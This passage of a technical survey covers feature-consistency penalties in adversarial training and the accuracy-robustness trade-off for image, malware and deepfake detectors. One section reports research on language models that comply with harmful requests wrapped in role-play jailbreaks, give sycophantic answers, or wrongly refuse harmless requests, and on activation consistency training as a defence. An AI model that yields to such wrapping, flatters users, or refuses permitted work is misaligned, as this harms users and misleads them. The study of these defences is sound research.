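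Weight decay, a common extra penalty on large weights, discourages this escape, but fixed targets are a stronger remedy. If the clean features must stay at (3, 4), shrinking the altered ones to (0.4, 0.3) raises the squared distance from 2 to 20.45. A stop-gradient alone doesn't fix the targets, because the clean features still come from weights that change with every batch. The frozen second network in THAT does fix them. When Wu and colleagues instead let it slowly follow the network in training, clean accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.8% and robust accuracy from 44.2% to 43.0%. Shrinking can't explain this result, because their features have unit length in both versions.

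Cosine distance can also be small when an attack still changes the prediction. In the third row of the table, the network has an extra hidden unit that always outputs 100 and that the next layer ignores. The predictions are the same as in the first row, but cosine distance and relative change are close to zero. In the last row, the altered vector is half as long as the clean one but points in the same direction, so the cosine distance is zero. With final weights of (1, 1) and a bias of −10, the logit still drops from 4 to −3, and the predicted probability falls from 98% to 5%, turning a detection into a miss.

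Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint*, remove the effect of scale in another way. They subtract the mean of a layer's features, divide by their standard deviation, and penalise the sum of absolute differences between the result and a learned pattern for the correct class. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which differ by 4, and multiplying either original vector by a positive number doesn't change this. But (0, 100) also becomes (−1, 1), so it gets the same penalty as (3, 4).

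Many methods compare compressed versions of the features. During training, MOREL passes the features through an extra linear layer with 128 outputs and computes the cosine distance between the results. The classifier still uses the original features, which can differ even when their compressed versions match. For example, a layer that only added two features together would turn both (3, 4) and (4, 3) into 7.

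MOREL's results suggest that high feature similarity is weak evidence of robustness. After training on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the features of clean and altered training images was above 0.997 in all three versions of the method. Yet accuracy on altered test images was only about 46% under AutoAttack, the standard battery of four attacks. Hotegni and Peitz measured the similarity after another temporary module had mixed the features of images with the same label, which may have raised it. Some of the gap must also come from measuring similarity on training images but accuracy on test images.

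### Whole distributions

The measures so far compare each file with its own altered copy. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole collection of clean features with the whole collection of altered ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_i, z_j) + \mathbb{E}\,k(z'_i, z'_j) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_i, z'_j)$$

Here $k$ is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, and each average runs over pairs of files. MMD² is the squared distance between the two means when the kernel is the dot product. With other kernels, it also reflects differences in spread and shape.

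MMD does not depend on which altered copy belongs to which file. Suppose each file has a single internal feature, and a batch contains one malicious file with value 1 and one benign file with value −1. An attack that swaps the two values flips both verdicts, but the original and altered batches contain the same values, so the MMD between them is zero with any kernel.

Centre loss closes this gap by using the labels. In its usual form, it is the squared distance between each file's features and a centre for its class, which training updates as it goes:

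$$\sum_i \|z_i - c_{y_i}\|^2$$

If clean and altered files share the same centres, the swap in the example incurs a large penalty. But the formula doesn't keep the centres of different classes apart, and a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features, as it can with any squared distance.

*HARD-Xception* (Vagadiya, Sen and Hasan, 2026) describes a deepfake detector that combines both losses with PGD training. The detector splits each face image into frequency bands, sends each band through its own branch of the network and merges the resulting features before classifying the image. The abstract reports better recall (the share of fakes caught) under attack and on unfamiliar datasets, but calls the experiments preliminary. The frequency branches or the PGD training could be responsible for much of the improvement.

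### Pushing other inputs away

A contrastive loss pulls the altered copy towards its clean original and also pushes it away from other inputs. THAT uses this form:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z'\cdot z/\tau)}{\exp(z'\cdot z/\tau)+\sum_{k}\exp(z'\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

All the vectors have unit length. The $z_k$ are the features of other clean images, called negatives, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is high for a network that computes the same features for every image, which rules out the most trivial way of being consistent.

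The loss measures how close the clean and altered features are relative to other inputs, though. Scaled to unit length, (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.96. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a single negative at (1, 0), the loss is 0.18. If the negative is at (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the loss is below 0.0001, although the clean and altered features haven't moved. Once every other input is far away, the loss does little to bring the two features closer together.

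The choice of negatives needs particular care in a security classifier. THAT draws negatives at random, and with 1,000 image classes, hardly any share the altered image's class. In a malware dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, about half the negatives would have the same label as the altered file, so the loss would push malicious files away from one another.

Park and colleagues use the labels to avoid this. In their loss, every clean image of the same class counts as a target for the altered copy:

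$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{\exp(z'\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a}\exp(z'\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

$P$ is the set of clean images with the correct label, and $a$ runs over all clean images in the batch. Forcing examples with the same label to have similar internal features makes sense for pictures of cats, which have a lot in common. "Malicious" is a much looser category, and doing the same for ransomware and spyware could erase distinctions that the classifier needs.

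### What the attack maximises

The altered copies can come from an attack on the classification loss, as in THAT, or on the feature distance. Attacking the classification loss finds changes that push the classifier toward a wrong verdict, but it may miss large feature changes that haven't flipped the verdict. Attacking the distance finds the largest feature changes, including harmless ones. With final weights of (1, 1), for example, moving from (3, 4) to (4, 3) leaves the score unchanged. If the distance is squared, the attack must also start from a slightly altered input, as in virtual adversarial training, because the gradient is zero at the original input.

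Park and colleagues generate adversarial examples by maximizing their contrastive loss, to move an image's features away from its own class and towards the others. They compared the full method with two alternatives on CIFAR-10. Attacking the cross-entropy while training with a contrastive term gave 84.5% clean accuracy and 41.4% under PGD. Attacking a contrastive loss that compares altered images only with each other gave 87.6% and 43.0%. The full method reached 91.0% and 57.8%.

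These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the attack. The first alternative trained the whole network in one stage, whereas the other two methods trained the feature layers first and then the classifier. The full method also had a contrastive term for clean images, which the second alternative lacked.

Another test by Park and colleagues shows that changing a network's features is a different goal from changing its classification. They attacked the trained network by maximising its own contrastive loss, which fooled it on 29.0% of images. Ordinary PGD on the classification loss fooled it on 42.2%. A developer who tests a feature penalty only with the attack used in training could therefore overestimate the protection.

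### What image classifiers gained

The table compares networks with and without the feature-based part of the loss. The THAT networks were tested against 1,000-step targeted PGD on ImageNet, and the others against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 58.9% → 60.4% | 42.8% → 44.2% |
| Hotegni and Peitz, added to TRADES | 79.0% → 80.0% | 46.5% → 46.6% |
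| Park and colleagues, added to TRADES | 90.9% → 91.8% | 63.1% → 62.9% |

Clean accuracy rose by about one point each time. Robust accuracy rose noticeably only in THAT, where the network had no output penalty to begin with. The THAT test also used targeted attacks, which are easier to resist than untargeted ones, as the collapse of adversarial logit pairing showed.

Even the one-point gains may not all come from the penalty. Hotegni and Peitz trained MOREL on batches of only 8 images and found that larger batches made it less robust. They ran TRADES with its originally recommended settings. When they removed MOREL's contrastive term and its accompanying module, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points both on clean images and under PGD.

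Park and colleagues report a much bigger advantage for their method without TRADES. It reached 91.0% clean accuracy and 52.1% under AutoAttack, against 80.8% and 40.0% for TRADES alone. But Hotegni and Peitz got 46.5% from TRADES with the same type of network and the same penalty weight, so Park and colleagues' baseline may have been weak. The third row of the table is a fairer test because its baseline was among the best methods available at the time. Both networks in that row were also trained on a million synthetic images.

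These results concern penalties added to strong adversarial training, where evidence is still limited. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it an open question whether consistency penalties can improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness without extra training data.

Some much larger reported gains come from a method whose name suggests a feature-consistency penalty but whose loss doesn't contain one. Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FGAA* (fine-grained activation alignment), first measured how far attacks change which channels of a layer are active. A channel counts as active if its average activation is at least $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the largest one. Their overlap ratio divides the number of channels active for both the clean and the altered image by the number active for either:

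$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{|A(x)\cap A(x')|}{|A(x)\cup A(x')|}$$

If channels 1 to 4 are active for the clean image and channels 3 to 5 for the altered one, two of the five active channels are shared, so the ratio is 2/5. The ratio does not depend on how strongly the active channels respond, so it is 1 for the features (3, 4) and (4, 3), even when the classifier's decision changes.

The training method uses small classifiers inserted into the last part of the network, not this ratio. It multiplies each internal feature by the small classifier's weight for the correct class during training and for the predicted class once the network is in use. The "alignment loss" is the cross-entropy of these small classifiers on the altered image, and it doesn't compare $z$ with $z'$.

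On CIFAR-10, Kuang and colleagues report 62.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 86.6% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is higher than the 86.2% on clean images. An effective attack can't raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the Carlini–Wagner attack clearly wasn't working properly. When they aimed a 100-step PGD attack at the first small classifier alone, accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the 42.8% they report for ordinary adversarial training under 100-step PGD.

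The weight of the extra loss, $\lambda$, also mattered. Results changed little between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$ but got worse at $\lambda = 10$. At $\lambda = 20$, accuracy was 9.99% on both clean and altered images, about what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Kuang and colleagues think the extra term had outweighed the main classification loss.

### Matching activations in language models

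Large language models have a similar weakness. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-playing story, which is one kind of jailbreak. It may also answer a factual question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, a failure called sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as consistency problems. The plain prompt is the clean input, and the same prompt with the added story or suggestion, called the wrapped prompt, is the altered copy.

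Their activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(\text{clean})\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the vector of internal features at layer $l$ for token $t$ (a word or piece of a word), sg is a stop-gradient, and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ are the weights before this training begins. The targets are therefore fixed, and the model can't lower the loss by shrinking both sides. There is no cross-entropy term. The loss covers all layers but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

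Irpan and colleagues multiply the loss by 0.0001. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same factor and explains that activations in these models can exceed 100 or even 300. A difference of 100 in one feature adds 10,000 to a squared distance before scaling and 1 after. The 2026 version recomputes the clean activations at every step, so the targets can drift during training.

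Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into the model while it processed the wrapped prompt. Replacing the activations at every layer raised the rate at which the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophantic answers from 49% to 86%. Replacing them at a single middle layer raised it to only 65%. In a simple feed-forward detector, an exact match at one layer would make all later layers match too, but in a language model later tokens can still draw on information from the layers that weren't replaced.

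ACT worked about as well as training on outputs against sycophancy, but was much weaker against jailbreaks. Training on outputs teaches the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with its own answer to the clean one. In the table of results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first two columns show how often jailbreaks succeeded on two test sets, and the last two show how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests that looked dangerous.

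| Training | Jailbreaks, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks, WildguardTest | Wrong refusals, XSTest | Wrong refusals, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| On outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |

A chatbot's wrong refusals are like a classifier's false alarms. ACT caused fewer wrong refusals than output training, but it also stopped far fewer jailbreaks, so the two models are at different operating points. Irpan and colleagues mention that milder settings for output training reduced helpfulness less but gave smaller safety gains. A fair comparison would count wrong refusals from both models at the same jailbreak rate.

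They conclude that ACT had virtually no effect on wrong refusals. This is reasonable for the Gemma models. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, answered slightly more harmless requests after ACT than before. Gemini's XSTest result looks worse, but the test has only 86 requests, and wrong refusals rose by seven.

Fixed wrapped prompts are also easier to defend against than an attacker who adapts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports lower attack success on open-weight reasoning models even when small models were trained to attack each defended model.

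Like TRADES, ACT can train a model to make the same mistakes on altered inputs that it makes on the originals. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained against jailbreaks using only requests that the model already refused when asked directly.

When Gemma 3 4B was trained to resist sycophancy, training on outputs pushed the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while activation consistency training (ACT) barely reduced the output loss. Yet both methods reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount.

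## Why stable features can cost clean accuracy

A consistency penalty pushes a network to ignore any input feature that an attacker can easily change. Some of those features help classify unaltered files, so ignoring them can lower clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a simple classification problem in which no training method can avoid this drop in accuracy.

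### One strong feature and many weak ones

Suppose half of all files are malicious ($y = +1$) and half are benign ($y = -1$). Each file has one strong input feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature equals the correct label with probability $p$. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for malicious files and $-\eta$ for benign ones. With $\eta = 0.2$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 58% of the time, but the sum of many weak features is far more reliable because their noise mostly cancels.

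Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the attacker can change every feature by at least $2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using the strong feature alone.

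The proof relies on an attacker who subtracts $2\eta$ from every weak feature of a malicious file, which gives these features exactly the distribution they have in benign files. The strong feature still points to malware in 95% of the altered files, but it also points to malware in 5% of clean benign files, whose weak features follow the same distribution. No amount of training data would help a classifier tell these two groups apart. Labeling them malicious catches 95% of the altered malware but raises false alarms on 5% of benign files, while labeling them benign avoids the false alarms but misses that malware.

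The same reasoning applies when only malicious files are altered, as in security. The share of disguised malware that a detector catches is then at most 19 times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches no more than 19%, and at 0.1%, no more than 1.9%.

### A numerical case

Suppose a detector adds up 100 weak features with $\eta = 0.2$, giving each a weight of 0.1. For malicious files, the average score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so the score has the correct sign 97.7% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 lowers every weak feature by 0.4, which lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4. The average falls to −2, and accuracy drops to 2.3%.

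The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, since moving it from 1 to 0.6 doesn't change its sign. Replacing the weak features with the strong one raises robust accuracy from 2.3% to 95% but lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to 95%.

A detector could also combine both kinds of feature. The table includes the combination that is most accurate on clean files and a version that gives the weak features half as much weight. Both use only the sign of the strong feature.

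| Features used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Weak only | 97.7% | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Both, best for clean files | 99.2% | 94.1% | 9.8% |
| Both, half the weight on weak features | 98.5% | 96.0% | 28.4% |

Giving up the weak features raises the clean error rate to 5%, from 0.8% with the best combination. This is worthwhile if attackers have a budget of 0.4. If their budget is only 0.1, the detector in the last row is more accurate than the strong feature alone on both clean and altered files. A developer who prepares for a much stronger attacker than the detector will face can therefore lose accuracy on both kinds of file.

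### How the penalty removes weak features

Suppose an internal feature is a weighted sum of the input features, $h = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. As with any linear score, an FGSM step changes it the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} |h(x+\delta)-h(x)| = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With a budget of 0.4, the weak features, at a weight of 0.1 each, can together shift by up to 4, which is the whole distance between the average malicious file, at 2, and the average benign one, at −2. The strong feature, with a weight of 1, can shift by at most 0.4, less than a quarter of the 1.8 between its two averages. A squared-distance penalty would be 16 for the weak features and 0.16 for the strong one.

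Training moves weight from the weak features to the strong one to keep the penalty low while still separating the classes. Because the penalty doesn't use the labels, it suppresses informative features as much as pure noise if both are equally easy to change.

Adversarial training does this even without a penalty. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, Tsipras and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is

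$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

A weak feature with weight $w$ lowers the expression inside the brackets by $0.2w$ on average, but also raises it by $0.4w$ when the budget is 0.4, so it is best to drop the feature in training. When the budget is 0.1, it is better to keep it. A heavy consistency penalty could still remove the feature, which the table shows would reduce accuracy even under attack.

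Tsipras and colleagues checked the idea on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training cut the sum of absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7, which means that an attacker with their budget of 0.2 could shift the score by 2.7 instead of 8.2. On the training images, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack rose from 13.7% to 76.1%. (The test results have an error somewhere, because the hardened classifier's accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images.)

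A deep network also lost more clean accuracy as the perturbation budget grew. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. At the largest budget, using half clean and half altered images in each batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. With very little training data, though, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits.

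### Robust and non-robust input features

Real data don't come with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. To describe the same distinction more generally, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat any number $f(x)$ computed from the input as a feature, whether it is a single input feature or a combination of several. After scaling, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change:

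$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

In the numerical case with a budget of 0.4, the strong feature's average agreement falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the feature is robust. Each weak feature's average agreement falls from 0.2 to −0.2, so these features are useful but non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information about photographs. They picked a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. When the new classes were random, the alterations were almost the only connection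 between pictures and labels, so they must contain patterns that also help classify unaltered images.

Some attacks don't work through useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in a particular set of weights. Training that removes a blind spot needn't reduce clean accuracy. Non-robust features can also do harm without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. This doubt matters less for a detector trained on labelled files, where the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues applies fairly directly.

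### The case that the loss is avoidable

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the trade-off comes from current training methods. In four datasets, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance is 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. In a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three bad examples, with the same budget.

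If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a simple rule is accurate and also withstands any change smaller than $r$. For two classes it is the sign of

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } -) - \mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } +)}{2r}$$

where each distance is to the nearest member of the class. An attacked CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its original and therefore at least 0.181 from every image of another class, so the rule still labels it correctly.

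This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists for a given collection of images, but constructing it requires the locations of all members of each class, including those in the test set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on finite datasets don't guarantee perfect results on new data. They also object that the classes in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are overlapping bell curves, while the classes in real image datasets are separated.

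In the numerical case, this difference seems hard to detect by measuring samples. At a budget of 0.4, two files of opposite classes pass the separation test if at least one feature differs by 0.8 or more. With 100 noisy features, the chance that a random pair fails is less than one in $10^{38}$. Any dataset anyone could collect from this model would therefore look well separated, even though the theorem rules out a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy on new files. People easily recognise altered photographs, which is a better reason than sample separation to think that a robust and accurate classifier exists for photographs, but there is no similar reason to think one exists for lists of byte counts.

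Yang and colleagues' training results are stronger evidence. A CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks was 99.8% accurate on clean training images and 93.5% accurate when those images were attacked. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, and much of the trouble was in generalising to new ones.

They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. For TRADES with $\lambda = 3$ on the house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the first network had not reached the limit of what the data allow. But an ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so more than half of the original gap in clean accuracy remained.

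More recent theory hasn't settled the matter. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for data drawn from overlapping Gaussian distributions, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy even with unlimited data, except in special cases. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts an alternative view, that accuracy falls because the classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. Accuracy can also fall because two terms of the loss function push the same weights in opposite directions. Whatever its cause, the drop in accuracy has been hard to avoid in practice. Of the 184 robust image models that Bunzel compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, only two had higher clean accuracy, by 0.4 points each.

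### Whether security data fit either argument

The theorem assumes that an attacker can move every weak feature independently, in either direction, and can't flip the strong one. Malware rarely fits these assumptions. The shares of different byte values in a file must add up to one, so they can't all rise together. The attacker in the PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues could add keywords but not remove them. A feature that predicts malware very well, such as a telltale string the program doesn't need, may also be easy to change completely. A consistency penalty trained with small, equal changes to all features would keep that string as a "strong" feature and might discard weaker ones the attacker can't touch.

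The separation argument also has problems. Adding a megabyte of harmless content to a malicious program is a large change by any usual measure, yet the program still works. The relevant distance is between a benign program's features and the closest features an attacker can give to working malware. Flow records are coarser still, so a patient attacker's login attempts may produce the same packet counts and timings as an employee's. In that case, the classes overlap before anyone alters anything.

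For standardised input features, the theory suggests a rough check that compares how far a real attacker could move a feature with half the difference between its averages for malicious and benign files. If the attacker can move the feature further than half that difference, a robust linear detector gains little from using it. A deep network may be able to combine features in ways this check misses.

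### Medical images and deepfake audio

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks that could learn only from the alterations still did much better than chance. On tissue images the score was 59.2%, against 11% for guessing, and on chest X-rays it was 81.6%, against 50%. (The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.)

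Training networks with TRADES to rely mainly on robust features lowered their accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. On the tissue images, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. Under AutoAttack, the TRADES networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the ordinary ones dropped to almost zero.

These results fit the explanation by Tsipras and colleagues well, but they don't show that the whole loss was unavoidable, since TRADES also generalises poorly. The ranking changed when the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded. Average accuracy on degraded tissue images was 24.9% for the ordinary network and 45.8% for the hardened one, and four of the five datasets had the same pattern. A detector's "clean" inputs can also differ from its training data, for instance when software changes, so the loss on a test set that resembles the training data may overstate the loss in use.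 However, these degradations were artificial and are weak evidence of how new software would affect a malware detector.

Restricting the attack to some features can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *I Can Hear You* that a leading detector of synthetic voices relied on high frequencies that people barely notice and attackers can easily change. Their method, F-SAT, runs PGD only on the strength of the sound between 4 and 8 kHz and trains on both clean and altered recordings. The table compares F-SAT with adversarial training on the whole waveform. A miss is a fake recording labelled real.

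| Training | False-positive rate, clean | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate, waveform attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 24.1% | 96.5% |
| With random distortions | 2.4% | 5.3% | 33.9% |
| With distortions and waveform attacks | 5.3% | 17.5% | 87.6% |
| With distortions and F-SAT | 2.5% | 3.6% | 12.0% |

F-SAT thus improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy, but most of the clean improvement over ordinary training came from the random distortions. Clean accuracy also depended on which frequencies F-SAT attacked. When it attacked all frequencies up to 8 kHz, the detector missed 18.2% of clean fakes. This fell to 10.4% for 2–8 kHz, 3.6% for 4–8 kHz and 2.6% for 6–8 kHz, as one would expect if the network learns to rely less on each feature that is attacked.

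The comparison with waveform training is less convincing. A detector trained against waveform attacks should resist them better than one that wasn't, but it did far worse, so something probably went wrong in that training. The test attacks also took only two PGD steps, and the F-SAT detector might be much less robust to a stronger attack.

### Studies that found almost no loss

*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) reports that adversarial training maintained clean accuracy on phishing websites and network traffic, but its results show small drops, from 91% to 89% for phishing and from 74% to 73% for traffic. Only a fifth of each training batch consisted of altered examples, and each feature could change by at most 0.05 standard deviations, so theory would predict a small loss.

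The robustness results are harder to trust. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 even when the budget was 0.3. It did less damage than FGSM, which used the whole budget. The study's robustness index averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to 0.3, so with a working attack it can't be higher than clean accuracy. For the hardened traffic detector, clean accuracy was 0.73, but the index was 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. Both exceed clean accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that the detector became robust with little loss of clean accuracy.

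Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, 2026) adversarially trained five detectors of fake face images on several mixtures of attacks. They measured clean performance by AUC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real image. The AUC was 95.4% before adversarial training and between 94.3% and 95.5% afterwards. On a second dataset that the detectors hadn't trained on, it rose from 79.8% to between 81.7% and 82.9%. AUC summarises all thresholds, so the miss rate at a low false-positive rate could still have changed.

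Training on three attacks cut their success rate from 85.7% to 1.1% when the test images came from the same dataset and the attacker used the same type of detector. But Serrano and colleagues computed the test attacks against the original detectors rather than the hardened ones. A detector can learn to recognise traces of old attacks while still relying on non-robust features, in which case its clean accuracy need not fall. On the second dataset, the same training raised the attacks' success rate from 53.0% to 59.1%, so the protection depended heavily on the attacker's images resembling the defender's.

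### Separating the penalty from the rest of training

In all these studies, any loss of clean accuracy could come from the altered training data, so they can't isolate the effect of a feature-consistency penalty. Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, compares detectors trained with and without such a penalty. The attacker passes fake speech through a short audio filter tuned to fool the detector. Both kinds of detector are trained on speech filtered this way, and the penalty is on the cosine distance between the internal features of the original and the filtered speech.

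The results below are equal error rates (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common), each averaged over five training runs. The filter budget limits the energy of the change during training.

| Filter budget in training | Clean error, without → with penalty | Error under attack, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4% → 1.5% | 8.4% → 4.9% |
| 1 | 2.9% → 1.4% | 7.4% → 5.3% |
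| 4 | 1.9% → 2.6% | 6.3% → 6.9% |

The standard detector's error was 0.5% on clean inputs and 14.0% under attack. Training on worst-case filters at least doubled the clean error even without the penalty, and adding the penalty did not consistently change it further. Results under attack varied by several points between runs, so the apparent gains at the two smaller budgets are also uncertain.

In a smaller follow-up with three runs, Alavi also changed how the saved version of the network was chosen, selecting it on fakes from voice generators absent from the training data. This cut the standard detector's error under attack from 47.4% to 18.3% and its clean error from 10.5% to 5.1%, without changing its loss function. The filter-trained detector with the penalty, selected in the same way, had an error of 19.5% under attack and 10.5% on clean speech. The selection and test data came from the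 same collection, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

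## Conflicting gradients, shared normalisation and their repairs

Some of the loss in clean accuracy from a feature-consistency penalty may come from how training applies the penalty rather than from any limit in the data. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, point to two faults: the penalty pulls clean features towards altered ones, and clean and altered inputs pass through the same normalisation layers. Their method, AR-AT (asymmetric representation-regularized adversarial training), is meant to repair both. The evidence for AR-AT and for other researchers' rival explanations comes from image classifiers.

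### The two halves of the penalty

Waseda and colleagues start from the general feature-penalty loss and write its penalty weight as $\gamma$. The gradient of the distance between the clean features $z$ and the altered features $z'$ is the sum of two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta D(z', z) = \nabla_\theta D\big(z', \mathrm{sg}(z)\big) + \nabla_\theta D\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z\big)$$

Here sg is a stop-gradient. The first part moves the altered features towards the clean ones, and the second moves the clean features towards the altered ones. Waseda and colleagues call these purification and corruption. Because the attack has pushed the altered features towards the wrong class, corruption makes the clean input harder to classify.

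A network with one weight is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a malicious file has a single input feature of 1, the attack lowers it to 0.6, and the network multiplies it by $w = 2$ to get the logit. The clean feature is then $z = 2$ and the altered one $z' = 1.2$. With squared distance, the gradients with respect to $w$ are:

| Loss term | Gradient | Effect of training on w |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean file | −0.12 | raises it |
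| Cross-entropy, altered file | −0.14 | raises it |
| Penalty, altered towards clean | −0.96 | raises it |
| Penalty, clean towards altered | +1.60 | lowers it |
| Whole penalty | +0.64 | lowers it |

Increasing the weight makes both correct verdicts more confident, which lowers the two cross-entropies but raises the whole penalty. This is a gradient conflict, in which two loss terms pull the same parameter in opposite directions. In a network with many weights, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. A stop-gradient on $z$ removes the +1.60 and therefore the conflict.

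The stop-gradient also removes a useful part of the gradient, the part that accounts for changes in the clean feature. The penalty then raises the altered feature, but the clean feature rises faster, so the gap between them, $0.4w$, widens instead of closing. A deep network has other ways to bring features together, but Waseda and colleagues still found a larger distance between clean and altered features with the stop-gradient than without it.

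They measured the conflict in ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The average cosine between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss was 0.06 for the plain penalty and 0.68 with the stop-gradient. When they trained with only the part of the penalty that pulls clean features towards altered ones, the gradients conflicted strongly. They also report that the gradients conflicted on over 40% of the parameters under the plain penalty. Two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half of the parameters and have a cosine near zero, so the plain penalty seems roughly neutral for classification overall, with a helpful half and a harmful half that nearly cancel.

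### Why shared normalisation fits neither kind of input

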